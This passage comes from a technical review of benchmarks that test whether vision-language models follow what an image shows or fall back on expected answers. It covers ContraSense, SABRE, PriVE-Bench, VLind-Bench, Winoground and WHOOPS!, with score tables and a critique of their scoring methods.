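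CAIT has no normal pictures, so it doesn't measure how often a model would get the ordinary version right. The unusual sentence is also always the correct one. People who noticed this after a few scenes could have answered the rest without looking closely, so the human score may be somewhat high. A few pictures are also debatable. In one, a woman and a boy run hand in hand with the boy slightly ahead, and the answer marked correct is that the boy is guiding his parent.

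### Six questions about each ContraSense scene

Lin and colleagues published ContraSense in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated captions and questions for scenes that break common sense in at least one of five ways, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev made the pictures.

| Violation | Example | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A wooden boat in a bathroom | 62.30 | 57.51 | 42.49 |
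| Attribute | A black banana | 58.90 | 52.13 | 38.10 |
| Size or proportion | A cat towering over a city | 62.17 | 50.56 | 34.83 |
| Physical impossibility | A glass of water floating in mid-air | 61.56 | 54.72 | 35.61 |
| Function or state | A burning ice cube | 45.45 | 50.00 | 32.73 |

(Contra-Acc in per cent. A scene can belong to several types.)

Each ContraSense scene has at least two objects and six multiple-choice questions with five options each. The questions cover what an object is, what colour it is, how many there are, whether it is unusual, where two objects are relative to each other, and which description best captures what is odd. Five people checked the material and corrected or removed questions that gave away the answer, such as one about the colour of "the green tiger". They kept 4,698 questions, which at six per scene makes 783 scenes. This is consistent with the dataset's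 public page, *ContraSense* by LingLin00, which lists fewer than 1,000 images.

The main score, Contra-Acc, depends on the worst answer about each scene:

score for a scene = lowest score among its six questions

Contra-Acc = average of these scores over all scenes

Since an answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), a scene counts only if the model gets all six questions right.

| Respondent | Unusual scenes | Normal scenes | Difference |
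|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.03 | 86.08 | 26.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.02 | 91.95 | 37.93 |
| GPT-4o | 52.11 | 85.44 | 33.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.98 | 85.44 | 33.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.13 | 80.72 | 33.59 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 37.55 | 81.74 | 44.19 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 36.91 | 79.18 | 42.27 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 35.89 | 80.97 | 45.08 |

GPT-4.1's 60.03% is the share of scenes for which it got all six questions right, so its accuracy on individual questions could be much higher. A model that got each question right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right for about 61% of scenes. Lin and colleagues describe the score as about 60% "accuracy". They also call most models' results on function and state "near-random", but random guessing would get all six questions right for only one scene in 15,625.

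The newest model ContraSense tested, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025, more than a year and a half before the paper, so the results show little about what models could do by the end of 2026. GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage, since it wrote the captions and questions.

### Questions that need no picture

The difference in results between unusual and normal scenes is a flawed measure of override because the two sets also differ in other ways. For the normal set, Lin and colleagues asked for new captions that fit common sense, so the scenes and objects are different. They also replaced the questions about oddities with questions about function and common sense.

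Models hardly need a picture for some of these replacements. When the researchers substituted random noise for every image, the models still answered the common-sense question about normal scenes correctly about 95% of the time, but they did much worse on the matching question about unusual scenes. Many benchmarks allow some guessing, but 95% is extreme. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 49–60% of the questions correctly without the picture, compared with 57–94% with it.

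Lin and colleagues take the noise test as proof that models can't answer ContraSense's questions from common sense alone. That conclusion is fair for the question they tested, but the result also makes the normal scenes a poor baseline, because a model can use common sense to answer questions about those scenes even when it fails to read the answer from the picture.

This effect can be large because Contra-Acc requires six right answers. Suppose a model reads the answer from the picture 90% of the time and otherwise gives the usual answer, which is right for 80% of the questions about normal scenes and none of those about unusual ones. It gets 98% of individual questions right on normal scenes and 90% on unusual ones. Its chance of getting all six right is 0.98⁶, or 89%, for a normal scene and 0.9⁶, or 53%, for an unusual one. The difference of 35 points is about the same as GPT-4o's. The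 figures of 90% and 80% are made up, and the usual answer is right for some questions about unusual scenes, but the example shows that a drop of this size can occur even if a model always follows the picture when it can read it.

CDH-Bench's matched pairs don't remove this problem, but they rule out differences in the objects, questions and answer options. CDH-Bench also records which wrong answer a model chose, while Contra-Acc treats all wrong answers alike.

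### Do the scores fit the formula?

The average of each scene's lowest score can't be higher than the accuracy on the weakest type of question. If GPT-4.1 got all six questions right for 60.03% of scenes, it must have got at least 60.03% of the colour questions right, and likewise for every other type. Yet the paper's supplement reports that GPT-4.1 was only 35% accurate on colour and 31% accurate on whether an object is unusual.

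The two sets of figures cover different questions. For the supplement, Lin and colleagues hand-picked questions whose answers clearly go against common sense, and the percentages fit a total of 711 questions rather than 4,698. The largest group has 233 questions about whether an object is unusual, and GPT-4.1 got 161 of them wrong. Even if each error made it fail a different scene, 622 of the 783 scenes (79%) would be unaffected, so a Contra-Acc of 60% is possible.

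Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Contra-Acc to 8.68%, which gives the formula some indirect support. Ordinary accuracy on five-option questions should not fall far below the 20% expected from guessing, but a score that requires six right answers easily can.

Two of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores are harder to reconcile. On 162 selected questions about which description captures the oddity, it scored 20%, no better than a guess. To reach its overall Contra-Acc of 54%, it must have answered at least 63% of the other 621 questions of this type correctly. According to Lin and colleagues, every question of this type involves something that goes against common sense, so their stated rule for selecting questions doesn't explain the gap. Either the selected questions were much harder for some other reason, or the researchers scored the two sets differently. Accuracy for each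 type of question over all 783 scenes would show which explanation is right.

### Why the colour scores are near 30%

On the selected colour questions, seven of the eight models scored between 27% and 35%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46%. Poor colour perception is unlikely to be the cause, because small open models did well on the recoloured objects in Visual CounterFact.

Part of the answer is that the researchers chose the supplement's colour questions, of which there were only 100, because they go against common sense. If the formula holds, GPT-4.1 must have got at least 64% of the other 683 colour questions right. The 30% figure therefore describes a hard subset, not the models' usual accuracy on colour in unusual scenes.

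The answer format also lowers the models' scores somewhat. If a model had no preference for any letter, the rates at which it chose each letter, added up over the five possible positions of the right answer, would total 1. Gemini's total was 1.72 for option A and only 0.25 for option E, so it chose E at most 25% of the time when E was the right answer. Other models also tended to avoid E, perhaps because most multiple-choice questions in their training data have only four options. The marking program exaggerated the preference for A by recording an A whenever it found no letter in a reply.

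Lin and colleagues suspect two causes for the remaining errors, and each would produce a different wrong answer. If a model is asked the colour of a black banana on a green chair and answers "yellow", it has probably followed its prior. If it answers "green", it has probably confused the banana with the chair. The published scores count both answers as wrong. ContraSense's labels include the colours of both objects in every scene, so its makers could sort the existing wrong answers this way, wherever the answer options allow it, without testing the models again.

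## Newer models on edited images in SABRE and PriVE-Bench

ContraSense tested no models from 2026, but *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six that were available in July 2026. Their average scores ranged from 18% to 31%. The scores are low partly because the researchers set out to keep only pictures on which one of the six, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, had made a mistake.

### How SABRE makes and checks its pictures

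SABRE is a procedure for producing new tests. A researcher describes what to test, and GPT-5.4 turns the description into specifications with picture instructions, questions and answers. Image generators draw each scene and, for most types of test, edit one thing in it. The program then discards every candidate test that Gemini 3.5 Flash answers correctly. People check the rest, because a wrong answer may only mean that the edit failed or the question was unclear. They can reject a candidate, correct its answer or have a faulty patch of the picture redrawn.

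For one type of scene, Lan's team estimates that about 50 of every 100 candidates pass the filter. Reviewers accept 30 of these as they are, repair 10 and reject 10, so two in five of the apparent failures involve a fault in the test material.

The researchers used the procedure to make SABRE-Prior, which has four subsets of 100 cases.

| Subset | Example | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A bagel replaces a roll of masking tape in a busy warehouse | Four right answers: is the tape visible, and is the bagel visible, before and after the edit? |
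| Texture | A ceramic mug becomes furry | Four right answers about the old and new material |
| Attribute | A chair has five legs | The exact number |
| Language Elicitation | A closed box, with a question about its contents | Choosing "unknown" from four options |

The last subset tests whether a model says that the picture doesn't contain the answer. It involves no conflict between the picture and the model's prior, so the last column below excludes it.

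| Model | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language | Average (95% interval) | Average without Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 58 | 31 (27–35) | 22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7 | 52 | 17 | 17 | 23 (19–27) | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23 (19–27) | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 52 | 26 | 11 | 22 (19–26) | 26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 28 | 20 | 23 | 18 (14–22) | 16 |
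| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 28 | 16 | 23 | 18 (14–21) | 16 |

(Per cent. The intervals are approximations based on 100 cases per subset. A score on a single subset has a margin of up to 10 points either way.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first because it chose "unknown" much more often than the other models. On the three subsets with a real conflict, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average, even though cases were selected based on its mistakes. With a strict filter, it would have scored zero on every subset, as it did on Context. It may have scored above zero on the others because reviewers changed some pictures or answers after the filter, or because it answered differently on a second run.

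### Objects that models still report after their removal

The Context cases give the best evidence that expectation matters. After an edit, such as replacing the tape with the bagel, the six models said in 67–100% of cases that the expected object was still visible. Before the edit, they said in only 6–38% of cases that the unexpected object was visible. In both errors, the model says "yes" to an absent object that resembles the one in the picture, since the researchers chose pairs with a similar size, colour or outline. A general habit of saying "yes", or confusion between lookalikes, should have produced similar error rates before and after the edit.

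The filter exaggerates this difference because it kept the cases that Gemini got wrong, and Gemini reported the expected object in all of them. But the other five models show the same difference.

Most models also noticed the new object. Gemini confirmed it in 86% of cases, so it reported both the bagel and the tape in at least that many. The strict scoring hides this because it requires all four Context answers in a case to be correct. Gemini answered 66% of the individual Context questions correctly, but never all four in one case. Random guessing would get all four right in about 6% of cases.

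In Texture, GPT-5.4 confirmed the new material in 82% of the edited pictures and the old material in 70%, so it must have confirmed both in at least 52%. Confirming both may sometimes be reasonable, since a mug with a furry surface could still be ceramic underneath.

The Attribute scores are harder to interpret because Lan and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers gave the usual number of parts, or how well the models count the same parts in ordinary pictures. They also switched off extended reasoning for four of the six models.

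To test whether the low scores came from using generated images, the team edited real photographs to make 20 more Attribute cases. Gemini got six right (30%), compared with 26 of the 100 generated ones. With so few photographs, its true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so the control rules out only a large effect. Both sets went through the same editing procedure, so comparing them also can't reveal whether the edits themselves confuse models.

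### One model on five older tests

Lan and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on five older tests. PhD-CCS consists of generated pictures that break common sense. HallusionBench consists of pictures that people collected and edited, and covers both optical illusions and conflicts with common knowledge.

| Test | Images | Question format | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLind-Bench | 842 | Yes/no | 90.0 |
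| PhD-CCS | 750 | Yes/no | 82.3 |
| HallusionBench | 181 | Yes/no | 81.6 |
| ViLP | 900 | Open identification | 70.3 |
| VLMBias | 1,392 | Counting and yes/no | 60.3 |
| SABRE-Prior | 600 | All of these and multiple choice | 22.3 |

The three yes-or-no tests have the highest scores, and guessing could explain much of their advantage. Suppose a model reads the answer from the picture in a share *k* of cases and otherwise flips a coin. Then:

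accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2, so *k* = 2 × accuracy − 1

This gives 80% for VLind-Bench, 65% for PhD-CCS and 63% for HallusionBench. These figures are close to the scores on ViLP and VLMBias. But the correction is too large if the model gives the usual answer instead of guessing at random, or if a test gives credit only for linked questions. In CounterCount, which used the same pictures for both formats, average accuracy on altered pictures was only about 3 points higher with multiple choice than with open questions.

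The attribute probably matters too. VLMBias, where most questions involve counting, has the lowest score of the five tests. But the tests also differ in format and difficulty, so we can't tell from their scores how much each factor contributes. Asking the model both yes-or-no and open questions about the same pictures, for several attributes, would separate the effects.

Gemini 3.5 Flash has improved over earlier models much more on VLMBias than on ViLP, if Lan's team used the same measure. GPT-5 scored 31% on VLMBias, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 70% on ViLP.

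### What choosing failures does to a score

A test made up of one model's failures can't show how often models fail. Gemini scored 0% on Context after selection, but the team's own estimate gives a rough idea of its accuracy beforehand. If Gemini solves 50 of 100 candidates and 40 of the other 50 are valid, its accuracy on valid cases before selection is about 56% (50 ÷ 90), assuming the ones it solved were valid too.

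The effect on the other models is less direct, since the researchers didn't select for their mistakes. These models solved only 1–10% of the Context cases, so many of the same pictures are evidently difficult for them too. They would probably also score higher on unselected pictures, but nobody has measured by how much. Publishing the share of valid candidates that each model solved before filtering would show the difference.

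SABRE-Prior is still useful for finding weaknesses and checking whether a remedy corrects them. A set chosen without regard to model failures is better for estimating how common the errors are. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, kept a picture if two annotators who didn't know the intended answer both gave that answer. Their set covers counts, colours, shapes, directions and positions, with 650 normal pictures and 510 altered ones. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 75.2% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3.5-27B, which is also in SABRE, answered 44.1% correctly.

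A model that always gave the usual answer would score 56% on this set, because 56% of the pictures are normal. Qwen3.5-27B scored lower, so it must have been wrong about at least a fifth of the normal pictures. Prior override can't explain those errors, and whatever caused them may also have lowered its scores on SABRE-Prior.

### The five domains of PriVE-Bench

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the normal pictures and the breakdown of errors that SABRE's Attribute subset lacks. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, released in July 2026, pairs 722 original pictures with 1,469 altered versions. In the fashion domain, the researchers changed logos and monograms. In the industry domain, they changed common objects, for example by making a basketball a colour other than orange. In the medical domain, they replaced the tumour region in one type of MRI brain scan with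 the same region from another type.

Each answer counts as correct, as the expected but wrong answer (which gives the bias rate), or as some other response. The models, all older than those in SABRE, had these averages across the five domains:

| Model | Normal, correct | Altered, correct | Altered, bias rate | Altered, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 2.3 |
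| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3 | 31.6 | 66.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8 | 27.5 | 68.6 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9 | 39.7 | 53.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 |

These bias rates come from a deliberately hard version of the task. The prompt reminds the model of the usual fact before asking about the picture, and extended reasoning was switched off. Such a reminder can help or hurt accuracy, since most models did better on ViLP's unexpected objects when the question included a misleading sentence.

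The averages also hide large differences between domains.

| Domain | GPT-5: normal, correct | GPT-5: altered, correct | GPT-5: altered, bias rate | All eight: normal, correct | All eight: altered, correct | All eight: altered, bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object existence | 97.1 | 57.7 | 36.5 | 84.2 | 52.8 | 43.3 |
| Counting | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 83.1 | 17.0 | 77.9 |
| Fashion | 67.8 | 44.3 | 54.5 | 66.1 | 29.5 | 68.4 |
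| Industry | 72.6 | 85.1 | 14.5 | 85.7 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Medical | 60.8 | 31.5 | 66.3 | 53.4 | 34.6 | 59.2 |

Accuracy on normal pictures and the bias rate on altered ones both measure how often a model gives the usual answer, so the difference between them shows how much altering the picture changed its answers. For object existence and industry, the eight models gave the usual answer about 40 percentage points less often when the picture contradicted it. For counting, the difference was only 5 points.

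In the fashion and medical domains, the models gave the usual answer slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so their answers hardly depended on the change. In the medical domain, they were right about only 53% of the normal scans, so most of the models probably couldn't tell the types of scan apart. Few of them passed the normal-image control needed to test for prior override, although Sun and colleagues describe the 59% bias rate in this domain as prior-following.

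GPT-5's counting scores look more like prior knowledge overriding visual evidence. It answered correctly for 93% of the normal pictures and gave the usual number for 84.5% of the altered ones. But as with VLMBias, it may have recalled the usual number for the normal pictures instead of counting, so these scores don't show that it registered the altered count.

GPT-5 was also the only model to do better on altered industrial pictures than on the originals (85.1% versus 72.6%). Perhaps the reminder of the usual fact biased it toward answers that contradict that fact. The gap may also be partly due to chance, because the domain has only 58 original pictures and the margin of error on GPT-5's score for them could be as much as 11 points.

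### How often the newest models follow a clear picture

Models released later in 2026 did much better on a different test. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) asked models to complete statements about pictures from WHOOPS!, such as one about what sits on a pirate's shoulder when the picture shows an eagle instead of a parrot. They first gave each model the statement without the picture, and counted an item only if the model gave the usual answer. This answers the objection that ROME assumed the same prior for every model. They measured the image-win rate, which is the share of conflicts between image and prior in which the model prefers the answer the image supports.

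| Model | Conflicts | Image-win rate, unedited picture (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 318 | 90.1 | 86.2–93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 297 | 92.0 | 88.5–95.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 314 | 95.1 | 92.2–97.5 |

These rates exclude the 10–12% of replies that matched neither answer. Even if all of those were failures to follow the picture, the rates would still be about 79–86%. Eleven smaller open models had rates of 64–82% on the same source, but those rates came from comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two answers instead of letting them reply freely, so the gap is only a rough guide.

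The tasks are very different, which may explain why these rates are so far from SABRE's. SABRE's Context pictures hide a small lookalike in a crowded scene and were filtered for failures. The three newer models also used a small amount of reasoning. Training data may also have contributed, since WHOOPS! has been public since 2023 and the models may have been trained on its pictures.

Models that follow the picture on odd objects can still miscount. *BaseRSI* (2026) tests commercial models from late 2026 on two VLMBias pictures. For a bird with three legs, all 21 runs gave "two". For a wolf with five legs, GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" in all three of its runs, while the other 18 runs gave "four". Two pictures are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that some of the latest models still make this error.

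### Repeated tries and errors of perception

A single try can make a model look more dependable than it is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar questions, 79 of them with pictures. Each model tried every question six times. If it was right *c* times, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is:

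C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from *n*

A group's score is the product of this chance over its four questions, or the probability of getting 16 out of 16. One mistake in 24 tries lowers a group's score from 1 to 5 ÷ 15, or one third.

| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, vision groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
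| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 79.1 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 76.6 | 66.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 67.6 | 55.7 |

(Per cent.)

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 92% of the questions correctly on all 16 tries. If its mistakes were spread at random, that figure would be about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It was higher because the model mostly failed the same few questions on every try. Asking such a model again won't reveal the mistake. For the 18 models together, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

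Like SABRE, this test overstates how often models fail, because it includes only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models got wrong. Models also tend to miss the same questions. In groups of questions where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for an average of 61% of the failed attempts, compared with 43% if each model had failed at random. People also made some mistakes, correctly answering 91% of the questions they tried while working alone and without tools.

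A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounts (23%). A second model put the share of perception errors at 72%. Only 8% of the wrong answers came from a model answering the familiar version of a question and missing a changed detail.

That 8% doesn't measure how common prior override is, because most of the questions weren't designed to test images that contradict expectations. The counting errors are more relevant, and 173 of the 303 were off by one. One of the published questions asks how many mugs have no steam rising from them, which has no usual answer. Models can therefore miscount by one even when no prior misleads them, which may also explain some of their errors on VLMBias's five-legged animals.

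## Telling override from missing common sense and from failed composition

A model can score lower on strange pictures even when its expectations do not override what the picture shows. It may lack the common-sense knowledge that a question requires, or it may recognise every object but confuse which one does what. Three benchmarks help to tell these three causes apart. VLind-Bench is designed to isolate override, Winoground tests composition, and WHOOPS! tests whether a model can explain why a picture is strange, which requires common sense.

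### The Statue of Liberty with a sword

VLind-Bench has 302 items on 11 topics, including diet, habitat, history and weight. In one item, the Statue of Liberty holds a sword instead of a torch. Lee and colleagues put every item through four tests. Each test has one true and one false statement, and the model must judge both correctly, so a model that guesses at random passes a test a quarter of the time.

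| Test | Picture | True statement | False statement | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The normal statue | It is holding a torch | It is holding a sword | Judge by common sense |
| Perception | The statue with a sword | There is the Statue of Liberty | There is an umbrella | Judge by the picture |
| Common-sense bias | The statue with a sword, and a sentence that describes it | It is holding a sword | It is holding a torch | Follow the sentence and forget common sense |
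| Reliance on the prior | The statue with a sword | It is holding a sword | It is holding a torch | Follow the picture and forget common sense |

Suppose a model correctly answers that the statue normally holds a torch. It passes the knowledge test and moves on to the test for common-sense bias, where a sentence states that the statue is holding a sword. If the model still answers that it is holding a torch, the item drops out, because a model that rejects an odd fact in writing may reject it in a picture for the same reason. The model's answer from the picture alone counts only if it also recognises the statue in the altered picture. If that answer is a torch, Lee's team attributes the error to the prior.

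GPT-4 wrote 550 scenes for the benchmark, and three graduate students rejected those with unclear statements. DALL-E 3 then drew 12 pictures of each remaining scene. The students' checks left 2,274 unusual pictures, or seven to eight per item.

### How many items each model loses

The published percentages give the number of items each model failed on each of the first three tests. Some perception failures may be on items the model had already failed on another test, so the number of items that reached the last test can only be given as a range.

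| Model | Failed knowledge | Then failed bias test | Failed perception | Reached last test | Last test, items that reached it (%) | Last test, all items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 9 | 12 | 260–272 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4V | 30 | 25 | 44 | 203–247 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 59 | 56 | 29 | 158–187 | 79.0 | 65.5 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 36 | 57 | 7 | 202–209 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
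| MiniCPM-V-2 | 72 | 100 | 5 | 125–130 | 68.1 | 34.1 |
| LLaVA-NEXT 72B | 17 | 68 | 13 | 204–217 | 58.6 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-NEXT 34B | 59 | 93 | 43 | 107–150 | 61.1 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 121 | 107 | 24 | 50–74 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 101 | 92 | 62 | 47–109 | 57.8 | 28.0 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 125 | 127 | 80 | 0–50 | 14.6 | 21.0 |

(Counts are out of 302 items. The last two columns give the share of correct answers.)

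LLaVA-NEXT 72B failed the last test on 53% of all items, or about 161. It had passed all the earlier tests on only 84 to 90 of these items, so override could explain just over half of the failures. For Gemini Pro Vision the share is about a third, and for GPT-4o it is most of them. These figures are estimates because the last test averages over several pictures per item. Override may also have contributed to some of the excluded failures, but the tests can't show whether it did.

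The smaller LLaVA-1.5 7B failed both the knowledge test and the perception test on every item. A model that gave the same answer to every statement would produce that result.

LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B both scored 21% on the last test over all items, but 42% and 15%, respectively, on the items where they had passed the earlier tests. Lee's team concludes from this pair that the two scores are clearly uncorrelated. But the correlation across the ten models in the table is about 0.85, and InstructBLIP 7B's 15% is based on at most 50 items. The earlier tests therefore affect how we explain a model's failures more than how it ranks.

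In the bias test, Vicuna 13B, given only text, accepted the odd description for 80% of the items where it got the usual fact right. LLaVA-1.5 13B, which uses Vicuna as its language model, did so for 41%. LLaVA's lower acceptance rate therefore doesn't come simply from the language model it started with.

### What the earlier tests leave open

Passing VLind-Bench's perception test doesn't establish that a model saw the sword. A model can pass by distinguishing the Statue of Liberty from an umbrella, without recognizing what the statue is holding, and then answer "torch" by default. A better control would put the same sword in the hand of an unfamiliar statue.

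The knowledge test has the opposite problem. Its normal picture shows the torch, so some models may have passed by reading the answer from the picture. When the researchers replaced the normal pictures with a plain white image, GPT-4o's knowledge score fell from 93% to 85% and OmniLMM's from 88% to 79%. The researchers attribute the drop to the missing visual information and to the unfamiliar input.

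Some items test more than the ability to follow a picture. One weight picture shows a gummy bear lifting a filing cabinet on a seesaw, so the model has to infer from the seesaw which is heavier. On the last test, GPT-4o scored only 61% for weight, and OmniLMM scored zero. Another picture shows a knight on a motorcycle, and the answer key marks "Motorcycles were not available during the time of knights" as false. The picture doesn't make that statement false, so a model that judges it literally loses credit.

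The instruction to forget common sense has the opposite effect, because it warns the model that the picture may be odd. VLind-Bench may therefore understate how often models follow their priors when the question is neutral. In the July 2026 comparison by Lan and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90% on VLind-Bench, hardly more than GPT-4o had two years earlier, though the two scores may not use the same measure. Faulty items may account for some of the remaining errors.

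### Two pictures and two captions with the same words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) mainly tests whether a model understands how words combine, rather than whether it can override an expected answer. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions and found a photograph or drawing for each caption. Both captions in a pair contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Recognising plants and a lightbulb doesn't help a model choose between these captions, because both mention them.

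The model gives each combination of caption *C* and image *I* a score *s*(*C*, *I*) for how well they match. The correct combinations are *C*₀ with *I*₀ and *C*₁ with *I*₁. For each pair:

text score = 1 if *s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁), otherwise 0

image score = 1 if *s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀), otherwise 0

group score = 1 if the text score and the image score are both 1, otherwise 0

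The text score thus measures whether the model picks the right caption for each picture, and the image score whether it picks the right picture for each caption. Suppose a model gives the lightbulb pair these made-up scores:

| | "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" |
|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb among plants | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Plants inside a lightbulb | 0.65 | 0.70 |

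The model rates the right caption higher than the wrong one for each picture (0.60 to 0.55 and 0.70 to 0.65), so its text score is 1. But it rates the first caption higher with the wrong picture (0.65) than with the right one (0.60), so its image score and group score are both 0.

The text score and the image score each require two independent comparisons to be correct, which happens a quarter of the time with random scores. The group score requires the two correct combinations to have the two highest of the four scores. There are six ways to choose two out of four, so the chance is one in six.

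| Respondent | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

(Average scores in per cent.)

VinVL had the best group score of any model in 2022, but it was still below chance. One reason is that models often scored the same picture higher whichever caption they received. Most models scored zero on pairs whose two photographs came from the same series and looked very similar.

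### Failing without a prior against the right answer

In many Winoground pairs, common sense favours neither picture. In one pair, the first picture shows a person with a ponytail packing goods that another person buys, and the second reverses the roles. Another pair contrasts three people and two windows with two people and three windows. A model that chooses wrongly on these pairs has mixed up the roles or numbers without being misled by an expectation. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, describes this as a typical failure, in which models identify the right objects but swap their roles.

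Thrush and colleagues also checked whether the models gave higher scores to captions with more likely wording. They compared the models' scores with how improbable each caption was under GPT-2, an early language model. The correlations were between −0.07 and 0.01, so the likelihood of the wording explained almost none of the variation in scores. The models could still score familiar scenes higher, because an ordinary scene can have an awkward caption.

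Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, conclude that the models' main difficulty is probably connecting the words to the picture rather than telling the two captions apart. They wrote several paraphrases of each caption and examined how three models represented them. In two of the models, a simple classifier could cleanly separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other in more than 80% of cases. Yet adding the paraphrases to the Winoground test raised the group scores by one point at most.

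They also found that a low score doesn't always reflect failed composition, because many pairs require something else as well.

| Additional difficulty | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reasoning or knowledge | 78 | Knowing the French words for hot and cold |
| Unusual picture | 56 | An unrealistic scene |
| Unusual wording | 50 | "the water rests below the sail" |
| Ambiguity | 46 | A caption that fits both pictures |
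| Small or blurred detail | 38 | The colour of someone's eyes |
| No real composition | 30 | A "banana split" |

(A pair can have more than one difficulty.)

That leaves 171 pairs that test composition without these complications. The older models did poorly on those too, so the complications don't fully explain the failure. But a prior may have contributed to the errors on the 56 pairs with an unusual picture, and a single score for all 400 pairs doesn't show this.

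### Winoground scores since 2022

Models had improved a great deal by 2025. In *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025), GPT-4.1 reached a group score of 69.75%, compared with 58.75% for the previous best system, which used GPT-4V with elaborate prompting. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 because GPT-4.1 was the latest OpenAI model that provided the probabilities they needed. Models from late 2026 may well do better.

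Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score is too strict. They propose giving credit if the two correct combinations score higher in total than the two wrong ones. In the lightbulb example, the correct total is 1.30 and the wrong total is 1.20, so the model now gets credit. Under this rule GPT-4.1 scores 91.38%, and SigLIP-B16, a small model that matches images with text, rises from 10.25% to 67%.

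Zhu's group describes GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above human performance, but the comparison isn't fair. The new rule uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one picture, which raises the chance level from 17% to 50%. The people in the original study saw one picture and one caption at a time and only judged whether they matched, so they would probably also do better under the new rule. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, GPT-4.1's score and people's 85.5% are both about 83.

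SigLIP scores below chance under one scoring rule and well above it under another, so it must have had some information about which caption belongs with which image. A low group score therefore doesn't mean that a model has no grasp of word order.

### Explaining what is strange in WHOOPS!

WHOOPS! tests whether a model can identify what makes a scene odd. Designers created its 500 pictures by thinking of two things that go together and replacing one of them. For example, Albert Einstein with a notebook became Einstein with a smartphone. In *Breaking Common Sense*, Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues (2023) asked models to explain in one sentence what was strange, and crowdworkers judged the explanations. They also made normal versions of 100 pictures and asked models to tell them from the odd ones.

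| Respondent | Strange or normal? (%) | Acceptable explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 95 |
| BLIP-2, without training on the task | 50 | 0 |
| BLIP-2, trained on the task | 73 | 27 |
| GPT-3, given BLIP-2's caption | 59 | 33 |
| GPT-3, given a human-written caption | 74 | 68 |

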